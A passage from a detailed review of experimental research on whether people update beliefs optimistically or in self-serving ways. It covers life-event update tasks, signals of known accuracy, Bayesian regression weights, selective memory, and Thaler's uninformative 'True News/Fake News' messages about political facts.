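Correct sorting does not show how far each person should have updated, so in 2017 Garrett and Sharot also applied the Bayesian calculation to existing data from 32 people. Subjects departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good. Their personal likelihood ratios averaged 1.12, which was not significantly different from 1, and the average in another research group's data was 1.55. The ratios in the simulation by Shah and colleagues averaged 0.70, and Garrett and Sharot concluded that the simulation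 did not describe real subjects.

The average ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. If two-thirds of a group's ratios are 1/2 and one-third are 2, the average is 1, although most people consider themselves safer than average. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that people's average estimates can be lower for themselves than for others even when their average ratio is 1 or more.

Like the calculation in *Bayesian or biased?*, this one cannot detect a distorted prior. It treats the difference between someone's estimate for herself and her estimate for others as knowledge, but the difference may come from a wish. Someone with no special information who thinks the average risk is 40 per cent might put her own at 25 because she would like to be safe. If she then learned that the average was 30 and moved to 17.6, she would match the woman in the middle row and be classed as a perfect Bayesian. The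 calculation's results on updating also vary. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reports that most departures from Bayes' rule were conservative, and that pessimistic updating was more common than optimistic updating.

### Pleasant events as a check

Testing pleasant events should help separate optimism from a stronger response to downward corrections, because good news about these events raises the estimate instead of lowering it. Shah and colleagues found more updating on bad news than on good news about pleasant events, which suggests that people respond more to downward corrections of any kind. Garrett and Sharot attributed this result to the choice of events. Shah and colleagues had to make up rates for the pleasant events, some of which were near certainties, such as receiving a present at some point in one's life. Most of their rates for both pleasant and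 unpleasant events were also low.

To show how much this mattered, Garrett and Sharot simulated people who made a random first estimate and then moved a random part of the way toward the true rate. When they used the rates from two of the experiments by Shah and colleagues, every simulation produced significant optimism about unpleasant events and significant pessimism about pleasant ones. When they used rates centred on the middle of the scale, only 5 per cent of simulations produced a significant asymmetry, as expected by chance. These results undermine the evidence for pessimism, but they also confirm that the task can create an asymmetry without any motive.

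Garrett and Sharot then ran a new experiment about everyday events that could happen in the coming month, such as an argument with a relative. They asked 227 people which events had happened to them in the past month, used the answers to calculate each event's rate, and chose 54 events with rates centred on 50 per cent. Another 142 people did the update task.

| Average update (percentage points) | Good news | Bad news |
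|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant events | 10.66 | 6.62 |
| Pleasant events | 8.71 | 7.79 |

Good news lowers the estimate in the top row and raises it in the bottom row, so averaging the two rows cancels any general tendency to update more in one direction. People updated about 2.5 points more in response to good news than to bad. They also updated about 1.6 points more when the correction was downward than when it was upward, but this difference was not statistically significant in Garrett and Sharot's test.

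This is better evidence of optimism than the 2011 experiment because a bias toward lower numbers cannot explain the result. But Garrett and Sharot did not ask these subjects to estimate the average person's chances. Someone with good reason to think her life is more pleasant than average would have a ratio below 1 for arguments and above 1 for treats. If enough subjects were like her, they could look optimistic about both without being biased.

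### Neutral events

Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, took a more direct approach and removed the motive. In three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total, they ran versions of the update task with events that people do not find good or bad. Subjects still seemed to update more when an event turned out to be less likely than they had thought, which researchers would have called optimism if the event had been unpleasant. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways that Burton and colleagues could not interpret.

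Garrett and Sharot (2023) disputed almost every part of this in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*. The average event in the experiments had a rate of about 30 per cent on a scale from 0 to 100, which favours downward updates, as explained above. Subjects saw only about seven neutral events in each direction. The main statistical model also assumed that all subjects had the same asymmetry, which makes a chance result more likely to look significant.

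Burton and colleagues had run a fourth experiment, with 200 people, but left it out when they combined their results. Garrett and Sharot added it and reported four other methods of analysis. One found a clear asymmetry, and the other three gave p-values of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if none really exists. Garrett and Sharot counted these three as failures because they missed the usual threshold of 0.05. Missing the threshold is a fair reason to object to a claim that the effect is established, but results this close to it are not good evidence that there is no effect.

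They also ran their own experiment, without preregistering it. One hundred people judged 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, using the scale and range of rates from the 2011 study. They analyzed only the events each person rated as neutral, about 19 per person. Neither the size of the updates nor their relation to the errors differed significantly between upward and downward corrections.

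The Bayesian measures did differ between downward and upward corrections. The typical subject made 46 per cent of the revision that Bayes' rule required when the event was less likely than expected, and 67 per cent when it was more likely. The average shortfall was also larger for downward corrections, 0.08 against 0.04. If the events had been unpleasant, researchers would have called this pessimism. Centring the rates seems to have removed the asymmetry from the simple scores but not from the Bayesian ones. A study that uses the Bayesian scores therefore needs a neutral comparison even if its rates are well chosen.

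### Measuring the method's own asymmetry

The critics' best contribution to the design of these experiments is the neutral condition, whether or not their own version of it was sound. Researchers can score neutral events exactly as they score unpleasant ones, and any asymmetry in how people update about the neutral events must come from something other than a wish for good news. Suppose people update 6 points more when an illness turns out to be rarer than they thought than when it turns out to be more common, and the same difference for a neutral event is 4 points. If the method affects both kinds of event equally, a wish for good news can explain at most the remaining 2 points.

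That condition is hard to meet. Someone who has just run out of detergent knows that the average person's chance of buying some hardly applies to her, but she may have no such knowledge about cancer. Neutral events therefore need to match unpleasant ones in their rates, in how much people know about their own chances, and in how consistently people answer. Ideally, the same people would judge both kinds. About half the events in the 2023 experiment were not neutral to the people judging them, but the analysis excluded those events, so it does not compare neutral and non-neutral events within the same group.

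Some researchers have instead compared the same task under different circumstances. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* reports that 58 people tested outside the pandemic updated more on good news than on bad, while this bias faded among 65 people tested during it. An artifact that depended only on the scale and the events should not have faded. But those tested during the pandemic also had more confidence in the average rates and gave different estimates, so the amount of asymmetry produced by the scoring may have changed.

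Even a well-matched neutral condition cannot show how much any one person should have changed her estimate, because that depends on what she knows about herself. Experimenters avoid this problem when they replace population rates with signals whose accuracy they state in advance.

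## Good news and bad news from signals of known accuracy

In a typical experiment with signals of stated accuracy, subjects take an intelligence test and report the probability that they scored in the top half of a group. A computer then gives them a signal, "top half" or "bottom half", which they know is right with probability 3/4, and they report the probability again. The experimenter pays them for accuracy both times, using one of the payment rules described earlier. Little and Nunnari call these "right-answer designs", because Bayes' rule gives one correct posterior for each prior.

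People in the top half see the signal "top half" three times in four, and people in the bottom half see it one time in four, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A subject who starts with a 0.5 probability of being in the top half should move to 0.75 after good news and to 0.25 after bad news. These changes are equal only because she started at 0.5. If she starts at 0.6, she should rise to 0.82 or fall to 0.33, a change of 22 or 27 points. A researcher who compared percentage points would wrongly conclude that she overweights bad news.

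### Separate weights for good and bad news

Taking logarithms solves this problem, because it turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Good and bad news of equal strength then move the log odds by the same amount, whatever the prior. Researchers fit two equations to the reports:

after good news: log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds + β₊ × log 3

after bad news: log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds − β₋ × log 3

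Here δ is the weight subjects give their prior, β₊ the weight they give good news, and β₋ the weight they give bad news. A regression finds the three values that best fit everyone's reports. For a perfect Bayesian, all three are 1. The table shows what other patterns would look like in someone who starts with a prior of 0.5.

| Pattern | β₊ | β₋ | Belief after good news | Belief after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
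| Bayesian updating | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Conservatism | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| A wish that doubles the odds at each signal | 1.63 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Conservatism with a weaker wish | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

Conservatism lowers the weights on both good and bad news, while a directional motive makes them differ. In the last row, both weights are below 1, so the subject did not overreact to either kind of news. The only sign of her wish to believe is that she gave good news more weight than bad.

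If δ, the weight on the prior, is below 1, subjects update as though their prior were closer to 0.5 than they said. If δ is above 1, they update as though their prior were further from 0.5, which is a form of confirmation bias.

### Results that point in different directions

The first experiments of this kind seemed to show that the wish to believe affects how people update their beliefs. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people objective information about how their intelligence and beauty compared with other people's. After good news, people updated their beliefs roughly in line with Bayes' rule. After bad news, they paid too little attention to the strength of the signal, their updates were much harder to predict, and they became reluctant to learn more. The direction of the news made no difference in a neutral version of the task.

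Möbius and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, also found that people gave positive feedback substantially more weight than negative feedback and updated too little overall. Their subjects used signals that were right three times in four to judge whether they had scored in the top half on an intelligence test. When some of them later did the same task on behalf of a robot, both biases were much weaker.

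Ertac (2011) found the opposite asymmetry, with people giving more weight to bad news. Other researchers used news that affected people's money rather than their pride and found no asymmetry. *Desirability and information processing* (2017) tested whether people favour good news about an event they want to happen but that does not reflect on them, and found no support for the idea.

Barron's experiment controlled the priors as well as the signals. He told 222 people in London and Berlin the probability that a computer had chosen each of two urns, then showed them balls drawn from the chosen urn. One urn held five blue balls and three red, and the other held the reverse. Some people would receive £10 if the computer had chosen a particular urn. In his preferred estimates, the weights on evidence were between 1.02 and 1.14 for people with this stake, and 1.09 and 1.16 for people without it.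 The weights on good and bad news never differed significantly.

Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2022) counted three experiments in which people updated more on good news than on bad, and five that did not support this. Such a count cannot settle the question, because it gives a small, imprecise experiment the same weight as a large one and does not distinguish a null result about money from one about intelligence.

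### A bias that also appears with dice

Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, combined pride, money and neutral events in one experiment with 326 people, recruited mainly from students at New York University. Almost all judged how likely four events were. Two were outcomes of virtual dice rolls, each with a probability of about 11 or 12 per cent. The third was whether the subject had estimated the temperature in New York on a particular day to within five degrees Fahrenheit. The fourth was whether the subject had scored in the top 15 per cent on a quiz of maths and English, although about three in ten subjects judged a randomly chosen stranger's score instead.

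For each event, subjects drew a token from a bag to find out whether they could win an extra $80 if the event had happened. They then received three signals, each right with probability 2/3, and reported their belief before the first signal and after each one.

| Events | Weight on "it happened" | Weight on "it did not happen" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events with money or pride at stake | 0.59 | 0.78 | −0.19 |
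| All events with nothing at stake | 0.58 | 0.81 | −0.24 |
| Own quiz score | 0.59 | 0.83 | −0.24 |
| A stranger's quiz score | 0.71 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Weather estimate | 0.68 | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Easier dice event | 0.48 | 0.82 | −0.35 |
| Harder dice event | 0.40 | 0.89 | −0.48 |

Subjects gave less weight to signals that an event had happened than to signals that it had not, whether or not they wanted it to happen. If Coutts had run only the quiz, subjects would have seemed pessimistic about themselves, because they underweighted good news about their own scores but treated good and bad news about strangers alike. Strangers are an imperfect control because people also start with lower priors for them than for themselves. The dice events show that the larger gap for one's own score need not involve pride.

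As in the life-event task, a departure from Bayes' rule, including conservatism, is weak evidence of a motive without a neutral comparison. In earlier experiments women had updated less than men, and researchers suggested that lower self-confidence might explain this. Coutts found the same difference when people judged neutral events, where self-confidence is a poor explanation.

### Learning about political facts

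Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, applied the method to politics. In September 2015 he recruited 990 Americans online and showed each two factual statements, one that favoured Democrats if true and one that favoured Republicans. One statement was that inflation-adjusted household income had fallen by more than 4 per cent in Barack Obama's first term. People estimated the probability that a statement was true, then received four signals in turn, each right with probability 3/4, and gave a new estimate after each one.

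Participants gave each signal 73 per cent of the weight that Bayes' rule requires, and δ was 0.61. Democrats and Republicans started with different beliefs but moved in the same direction. The statement about household income was true, and after four signals the average probability that Democrats gave it had risen from 50 to 70 per cent, and the average for Republicans from 63 to 74. Under Bayes' rule, someone who started at the overall average of 58 per cent and received three correct signals and one incorrect one would have reached 93.

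Hill then found that people gave a weight of 1.06 to signals that agreed with their first belief and 0.59 to signals that did not. This comparison tests confirmation bias in the sense used here, though Hill treats it as a test of motivated reasoning, because he sorted the signals by what people believed rather than what they wanted to be true. For example, a Republican may have correctly believed that Obama won the 2012 election comfortably without being pleased about it.

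The difference between the two weights was no larger among people who supported a party than in the whole sample. This suggests that partisans do not cling to their initial beliefs more than independents do, but it does not show whether they favour news that suits their party. Hill also acknowledges that a clear signal from a computer is unlike the competing reports that citizens have to interpret. People who learn fairly from such a signal might still distort those reports.

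### Conservatism can hide a small motive

Most of these experiments found that people update in the right direction but too little. Little and Nunnari cite a 2019 review by Benjamin as evidence that people generally follow Bayes' rule imperfectly. Thaler argues that such unmotivated errors can be so much larger than the effect of a motive that an experiment cannot detect that effect.

In the experiment by Coutts, 41 per cent of reports were the same as the previous report, and these accounted for all of the conservatism. Only 9 per cent of people changed their answer after every signal. Suppose a wish creates a gap of 0.20 between the weights on good and bad news, but only among reports that change. With 41 per cent unchanged, the average gap falls to 0.12, and the experimenter needs nearly three times as many observations to detect it as if every report changed. Paying more for accuracy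 may not help, since people updated in much the same way whether the prize for accuracy was $3, $10 or $20.

Coutts found that the gap was 0.05 more favourable to good news when people had something at stake. The reported significance level implies a margin of error of about 0.15, so the data are compatible with a true effect as large as 0.20. An effect of that size would multiply the odds by 1.07 with each of these signals, which is too small to notice after one signal but would roughly double the odds after ten. The experiment rules out a strong motive in the average subject, but not a weaker one that could matter to someone who receives feedback every week.

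Researchers may also discard some of the evidence when they drop reports that move in the wrong direction, as they usually do, assuming that the subject was confused. This removed 4.8 per cent of Coutts's observations and about 10 per cent of those of Möbius and colleagues. But someone who becomes more confident after bad news may be resisting it in an extreme way. Coutts notes that Buser and colleagues (2018) found an asymmetry in favour of good news when they considered wrong-direction reports, though they otherwise found none.

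Conservatism has at least two possible sources that are not errors. A subject who follows Bayes' rule exactly but thinks that a "3/4" signal is right only 65 per cent of the time will give all news a weight of 0.56. As noted earlier, most subjects in one recent experiment behaved as though they had some such doubt. Conservatism may also serve a motive. In Möbius and colleagues' model, people who benefit from thinking well of themselves should both favour good news and update too little. If so, correcting for conservatism would also remove part of the motive's effect. Subjects were less conservative in their robot task, which fits this account, but Coutts found equal conservatism for neutral events, which does not.

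### Errors in the reported prior

The regression uses the prior that a subject reports, which may differ from the one she holds. She may round it, type it carelessly or find it hard to put a number on her belief. These random errors make the reported prior a worse predictor of the posterior, so they lower δ even if she updates perfectly. The regression then attributes to the signals the part of her belief that δ no longer explains.

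Suppose people are somewhat overconfident, with priors of about 0.6, and update perfectly. If errors lower δ to 0.6, the first term of the equation leaves out four-tenths of the average log prior odds. Because the missing odds favour the good conclusion, they make good news seem more powerful than it was and bad news less so. The estimated weights are then about 1.15 for good news and 0.85 for bad news, and the researcher would wrongly infer a directional motive. If the average prior were below 0.5, the same errors would make people look pessimistic.

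Errors can explain little of the apparent pessimism in Coutts's results. Subjects had an average prior of 36 per cent, so errors would have produced apparent pessimism about every event, with or without a stake, which matches the direction of the results. But the pattern persisted when Coutts looked only at priors above 50 per cent, where errors should have reversed it. It also persisted when Coutts corrected the estimate of δ using people's earlier beliefs or the beliefs they should have held.

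These errors may explain more of the difference that Hill found. Suppose people give every signal a weight of 0.8 and their beliefs average 70 per cent in whichever direction they lean. If errors lower δ from 1 to 0.6, the weight will appear to be 1.11 for signals that agree with their first belief and 0.49 for signals that disagree, a larger gap than Hill found. But Hill showed people their previous answer each time, so they could update from the number they had reported. Some of them may really have given their priors too little weight.

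Assigning the prior avoids most of this difficulty. In Barron's experiment, people's own reports gave a δ of about 0.9. It rose to about 0.99 when he corrected for errors in those reports, using the correct beliefs calculated from the priors and signals he had given people. The apparent neglect of priors therefore came mostly from how he measured them. The priors he assigned were also spread evenly around 50 per cent, so errors could not favour either conclusion. An experimenter cannot assign priors this way when the question is how intelligent someone is.

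### Who gets the good news, and how often

A test of intelligence creates another problem, because good news goes mainly to people who did well. If signals are right three times in four, people in the top half receive 75 per cent of the good news and 25 per cent of the bad. Suppose they give all signals a weight of 1, and people in the bottom half, who find probabilities harder, give all signals a weight of 0.6. The average weight is then 0.9 for good news and 0.7 for bad news, although each person gives both the same weight.

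Coutts found weak evidence that people with higher quiz scores responded more to good news, but Möbius and colleagues found that neither asymmetry nor conservatism was significantly related to ability, so their result is hard to explain by differences in ability. Researchers can also hold ability constant by comparing how the same people respond to good and bad news.

The mix of signals may also matter. Because Coutts used unlikely events, 63 per cent of the signals were "no", meaning that the event had not happened. By the third signal, people who had received one "yes" and two "no" signals gave a weight of 0.31 to "yes" and 0.97 to "no". Among people who had received two "yes" signals and one "no", the weights were 0.86 and 0.56. Both groups gave too little weight to the signal they had received less often. Order also made a difference among people whose first two signals were one of each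 kind. Those who had seen the "no" first gave more weight to a "no" in the third round than to a "yes", while those who had seen the "yes" first weighted the two about equally.

Coutts suggests that this could explain why earlier experiments disagreed, since favourable signals were less common in Ertac's experiment. Ertac's signals also differed in kind, because being told she was at the top left a subject with no uncertainty, while being told she was not at the top ruled out only one possibility. However, Coutts had not planned this analysis, and it explains only half the disagreement. Eil and Rao and Möbius and colleagues used signals that were balanced on average, so an aversion to rare signals should have produced no asymmetry in their experiments. Yet their subjects favoured good news, and did so less or not at all when the news was not about themselves.

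### Whether the truth is about to come out

Drobner tested a different explanation, based on how long people can enjoy a flattering belief. His dissertation, *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence*, summarizes a laboratory experiment published in 2022 in which people updated their beliefs about their own rank. People favoured good news if they did not expect to learn their true rank soon, but treated good and bad news alike if they knew they would.

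This is better evidence of a motive than a single comparison of good and bad news. Errors in the reported prior, differences in ability and an unbalanced mix of signals could each create an asymmetry, but they should do so whether or not people expect to learn the truth. It is less clear how the announcement worked. People who expect to learn the truth may gain less from a pleasant belief, or they may think harder to avoid being proved wrong. Either way, their goals affected how they interpreted the news.

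The explanation also fits some of the conflicting results. Someone who stands to win money if an event has happened will usually find out when the experimenter pays her, so she has little time to enjoy believing that she has won. A person who takes an intelligence test may never learn her exact rank. That could be why some experiments on intelligence have found an asymmetry while experiments with money mostly have not. But pride and money differ in other ways, and Ertac's subjects gave more weight to bad news even though they were judging their own performance. An experimenter could test the explanation by paying some people at once and others a month later, with the same stakes and the same signals.

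### When bad news fades from memory

All these experiments measure belief within minutes of the signal. A motive may have more effect later, when people have had time to forget. Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback about their performance on an intelligence test. Negative feedback changed their beliefs at first, but this effect faded over a month, while the effect of positive feedback lasted. Little and Nunnari write that Zimmermann and several other researchers have found that people recall pleasant information about intelligence tests and their investments' performance more accurately than unpleasant information.

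Suppose everyone starts with a belief of 0.5 that she is in the top half and updates perfectly, so that good news raises the belief to 0.75 and bad news lowers it to 0.25. If half the people who received bad news have forgotten it a month later and gone back to 0.5, the average belief in that group is 0.375. The average weight on bad news has fallen from 1 to 0.5, while the weight on good news is still 1. The average belief across both groups is now 0.56, although only half of all people are in the top half. An experimenter who measured beliefs only on the first day would have found no bias.

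Forgetting need not bias people who understand how their memory works. If someone knows that she received feedback and that she always remembers good news, she can infer from a blank memory that the news was bad, and she should go back to 0.25. Little and Nunnari cite substantial evidence that people do not correct for this kind of selection.

Selective memory does not prove a motive either. People who think they are clever may forget a bad result because it does not fit what they believe about themselves, just as they might forget a surprising fact about a stranger. To separate hope from expectation, an experimenter could look at people who expected to do badly. If they too forget bad news faster than good, expectation cannot be the reason. Thaler considers the evidence more consistent for motivated memory than for motivated updating, but points out that the memory evidence does not show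 that people distort new information when it arrives.

### Priors that were already wrong

An experimenter who knows the signal's accuracy can work out how far a belief should move, but not where it should have started. If a wish had doubled someone's odds before the experiment began, as in the earlier example, her weight on both good and bad news would still be exactly 1.

Comparing people's updating with Bayes' rule can miss large errors in their priors. In Coutts's experiment, people's beliefs after each signal averaged 34 per cent, close to the 33 per cent that Bayes' rule required given their priors. But those priors averaged 36 per cent, and the events happened only about 15 per cent of the time. Wishful thinking cannot be the whole explanation, because people also overestimated dice events in which they had no stake. Experiments on beliefs about one's own intelligence have no such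 objective figure to compare with the prior.

Memory could connect the two kinds of distortion. A student who has spent years forgetting her worst marks will start the experiment with a prior that is too high. If she then updates on the signals without bias, the regression will classify her as a Bayesian, even though a motive shaped her prior.

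## Messages that are uninformative but welcome or unwelcome

A signal of known accuracy is informative, so a subject's ordinary mistakes in updating, such as conservatism, can hide motivated reasoning or be mistaken for it. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), Thaler avoided this problem by sending people messages that should not change a Bayesian's answer. If people still respond differently to welcome and unwelcome messages, a mistake in weighing evidence cannot be the reason.

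### Why a Bayesian learns nothing about the source

In one question, Thaler told subjects that there were 54 murders per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. He assumed that Republicans would like the answer to be high and Democrats would like it to be low. Each subject gave the number that she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of her belief. A computer then chose at random between "True News", which always sends true messages, and "Fake News", which always sends false ones. The subject saw a message from the chosen source, without its name, that the answer was greater than her guess or less than it. She then reported the probability, in tenths, that the message came from True News.

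The payment rule made a subject's best guess the median of her beliefs. She lost one point for each unit between her guess and the answer, and points raised her chance of winning $10. Raising her guess by one unit gains her a point if the answer is higher and loses her one if it is lower, so she should choose the guess that the answer is equally likely to be above or below.

Suppose she guesses 56 and the message is "greater than 56". True News sends this message if the answer is above 56, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below 56. She gives each case a probability of 1/2, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message should not change the probability she assigns to True News. She may be convinced that murder rose under Obama, but that is no reason to trust the message, because her guess already reflects that belief. A Democrat who guesses 50 gets a message comparing the answer with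 50, which should be equally uninformative about the source.

Thaler's model adds a motive to Bayes' rule in its logarithmic form:

log odds of True News after the message = log odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × [m(True) − m(Fake)]

Here m(True) and m(Fake) measure how attractive it is to believe that the message came from each source, and φ is the person's susceptibility to motives, which is zero for a Bayesian. If a Republican is told "greater", believing that True News sent the message means believing that the murder rate was high, so the last term is positive. If she is told "less", the last term is negative. The middle term is log 1, which is zero, and conservatism only multiplies it by a smaller number, so it stays zero. Giving too much or too little weight to her prior about the source affects her answers to both messages equally.

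### Trust in messages that suit one's party

Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Of the 987 Americans who passed his attention checks, 627 preferred the Democratic Party and 270 the Republican Party, and he left the other 90 out of most analyses. The table gives eight of his nine political questions, with the average first guesses. The ninth was about how well supporters of one party had done in the experiment compared with supporters of the other.

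| Question | Democrats' guess | Republicans' guess | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murders per million Americans in 2016 (54 in 2008) | 49.6 | 55.9 | 53 |
| Percentage of children born into the poorest fifth in 1980–85 who left it as adults | 22.2 | 30.2 | 64.9 |
| Percentage of job applicants with Black-sounding names who got a call back (9.65 with White-sounding names) | 8.1 | 12.3 | 6.45 |
| Girls' average maths grade in high school (3.04 for boys) | 3.09 | 3.06 | 3.15 |
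| Violent crimes per 100,000 people in Germany in 2017, after it admitted Syrian refugees (224.0 in 2014) | 239.0 | 287.6 | 228.2 |
| Percentage of scientists who say climate change is mostly due to humans | 85.4 | 75.2 | 87 |
| Homicides a year in Australia after its 1996 gun law (319.8 before) | 184.5 | 230.0 | 318.6 |
| Republicans as a percentage of journalists who support either main party | 41.9 | 36.7 | 19.8 |

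In every row, the two parties' guesses differ in the direction Thaler predicted, although the difference in maths grades is tiny. A single fact told to everyone would have fitted one party's prior beliefs better than the other's. His messages avoid this problem because they compare the answer with each person's own guess.

Subjects thought that messages favouring their own party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other party (standard error 0.6). The gap was clearly above zero on eight of the nine topics. Thaler estimated it at about 4 points for people who only just preferred one party and about 14 for people who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest. Subjects also answered neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. They trusted welcome political messages 3.7 points more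 than neutral ones, and unwelcome messages 4.8 points less. After twelve questions they guessed how many of 100 other people they had outscored, and they were more inclined to believe a message that they had done better than they guessed.

The political gap was about 0.45 in log odds. In Thaler's model, a welcome message therefore acted like a signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in favour of True News, and an unwelcome message acted like an equally strong signal against it. The true effect may be larger, because Thaler showed subjects how many points each answer would earn, and in the urn experiment described earlier such information pulled reports toward 50 per cent.

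Half the subjects then guessed the answer to the original question again. They followed the message more often when it favoured their party, and this difference almost disappeared once Thaler controlled for how much they trusted the message. They were also more likely to follow a message that moved them further from the average guess than one that moved them closer. Following a message is reasonable for subjects who think True News is the more likely source, as the average subject did, but a Bayesian would have the same reason to follow it whichever party it favoured.

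Thaler did not register this experiment until May 2020, nearly two years after he ran it. But he preregistered a replication, which he ran in July 2019 with 1,050 new subjects. The gap was 7.1 points on political questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on new or reworded ones, with standard errors of about 1 point. It was 8.0 points on the question about subjects' own performance, although he had not preregistered that test. Second guesses again moved toward the subject's party, but the movement was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

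### How small a misreport could produce the gap

The argument that a Bayesian learns nothing depends on the reported guess being the real median. Suppose a subject has no motive and thinks the two sources equally likely, but really puts 54.5 per cent of her belief on the side of her guess that suits her party. For a welcome message, the two possibilities are

- True News sent it: 0.5 × 0.545 = 0.2725
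- Fake News sent it: 0.5 × 0.455 = 0.2275

She should therefore assign a probability of 0.2725/0.5, or 54.5 per cent, to True News having sent it. For an unwelcome message the same calculation gives 45.5 per cent. The gap is 9 points, as in the experiment, and she has followed Bayes' rule exactly.

An error of this size is easy to make. Suppose a Republican's beliefs about the murder rate form a bell curve centred on 56, and she is 50 per cent sure that the answer lies between 50 and 62. If she reports 55 instead of 56, she believes there is about a 54.5 per cent chance that the answer is above her guess.

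Random errors in the reported guesses would cancel out. To explain the result, Republicans and Democrats would both have to report guesses that were, on average, slightly less favourable to their party than what they believed. Expressive responding would produce the opposite. A Republican who exaggerates the murder rate to make a point believes the true rate is probably below her guess, so she should distrust a message that it is greater.

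Subjects' guesses could still err against their own party in a few ways, though. Because the experimenter pays for accuracy, a subject might give the figure she expects an official source to use, then judge the message by what she thinks is true. She might also report her average expectation instead of her median. If a Democrat thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that 90 per cent of scientists blame humans for climate change, and a 40 per cent chance that only 60 per cent do, his average is 78. If he reports that as his guess, he still thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the true figure is higher, which is the answer he would welcome.

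Thaler checked for the second error by also asking each subject for a range that they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer. In 32 per cent of cases the guess lay exactly in the middle of the range, which suggests that the belief was symmetrical, with the same average and median. The party gap was at least as large in these cases as in the rest, which is good evidence against skewed beliefs as the main cause. The check would not detect a subject who moved her guess and her whole range one unit in the same direction.

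He also considered whether people misreport on purpose, because the scoring rules reward it. Someone who thinks every number from 0 to 20 is equally likely can expect 95 points for guessing 10, and then 75 points for judging the source. If she guesses 20 instead, she can expect only 90 points for the guess, but she knows the answer cannot be greater than 20, so she can identify the source and earn 100. In the first round, subjects did not yet know they would judge a source. Their scores on guesses and on judgments in that round were close to their later scores, which suggests that they did not learn to exploit the rules. But the standard error of this comparison was 1 point, which is too large to detect the error that matters here. Someone with 54.5 per cent of her belief on one side of her guess can expect 75.2 points for judging the source instead of 75.

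People might also adjust their guesses toward what they think others would say. Thaler answers that this would have produced a similar pattern on neutral questions, and he found no such pattern. However, people who follow politics know roughly what the other side thinks about crime, while few have any idea what others think about the latitude of the country's centre, so they could adjust their guesses this way only on political questions.

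Thaler accepts that his results could also be explained if people answer the first question hastily, then think harder when they see the message and arrive at a belief that suits their party better. They spent about 15 seconds on the second page whether or not the message was welcome, so they did not dwell on good news. But this does not rule out the explanation, which requires only that they think again after both kinds of message. If thinking again reliably moves people toward their party's position, a motive may be causing that shift.

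None of these checks measures the probability the argument depends on. An experimenter could ask each subject, before the message arrives, how likely the answer is to be above her guess, and use her reply in place of 1/2. Even without that measurement, a motive is the more likely explanation of most of the gap, because misreports could explain it only if they went against both parties and on nearly every topic, but the exact figure of 9 points is less certain.

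### What subjects thought "Fake News" meant

Subjects may also have misunderstood the sources. If someone believes that Fake News sends true and false messages at random, she still expects it to send "greater" half the time, so the message remains uninformative about its source. But she may think that Fake News is biased against her party. If she expects it to send unwelcome messages 59 per cent of the time, the Bayesian probability that a message came from True News is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.41), or 55 per cent, if the message is welcome and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.59), or 46 per cent, if it is unwelcome. This again produces a 9-point gap without a motive.

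Someone with this view would also find a welcome message more informative about the original question, because even Fake News would seldom send a false one. Among people who gave the source the same probability, welcome messages should therefore have moved second guesses more than unwelcome ones. Thaler found no significant difference, though he acknowledges that his data are too imprecise to rule out that some subjects saw Fake News this way. Neutral names for the sources would have avoided the problem.

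### Good news about other people

Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, later used the design to test what kind of wish distorts judgment. Over 1,500 people answered questions on subjects such as infant mortality, global poverty and how many children survive leukaemia. Nearly everyone would like the answers to be encouraging, but the answers do not reflect on the person giving them. People rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7. In the same research, they rated messages that suited their party 5.3 points more likely to be true than messages that did not, and good news about their own performance 8.5 points more likely to be true than bad news about it.

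The result suggests that people do not distort a message just because it would make them happier. Thaler also ran two surveys with different participants, 470 in all. In one, most participants expected others to distort messages in favour of their party and themselves, but about as many expected distortion toward bad news about the world as toward good news. In the other, most participants expected all three kinds of welcome message to make people happier. The comparison does not settle whether people misreported their medians, since they have no obvious reason to misreport their guesses about leukaemia in either direction.

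In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) paid some message senders according to how truthful receivers rated them. These senders told the truth less often than senders without this incentive. They seem to have expected receivers to mistake a welcome message for an honest one.

### Flattering signals that may be copies

A motive could also affect whether people notice that a second piece of good news only repeats the first. The working paper *Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022) gave participants a short intelligence test and asked them for the probability that they had scored in the top half. A computer then produced two independent reports, each right with probability 2/3. One computer player showed the participant the first report. Another showed either the same report again or the second one, with equal probability, and did not reveal which.

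If the two signals agree, the second is more likely to be a copy, because a copy always agrees and a new report sometimes does not. For someone with a prior of 1/2, a new report agrees with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9. The probability that the second signal is new is therefore (5/9)/(1 + 5/9), or 36 per cent. In general, if μ is the participant's prior probability of being in the top half, the probability that the second of two "top half" signals is new is

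(3μ + 1)/(6μ + 4)

and for two "bottom half" signals μ is replaced by 1 − μ. A confident participant with a prior of 0.8 should give 39 per cent after two good signals and 31 per cent after two bad ones. She has no motive in this calculation, so Bolte and Fan had to adjust for each participant's prior.

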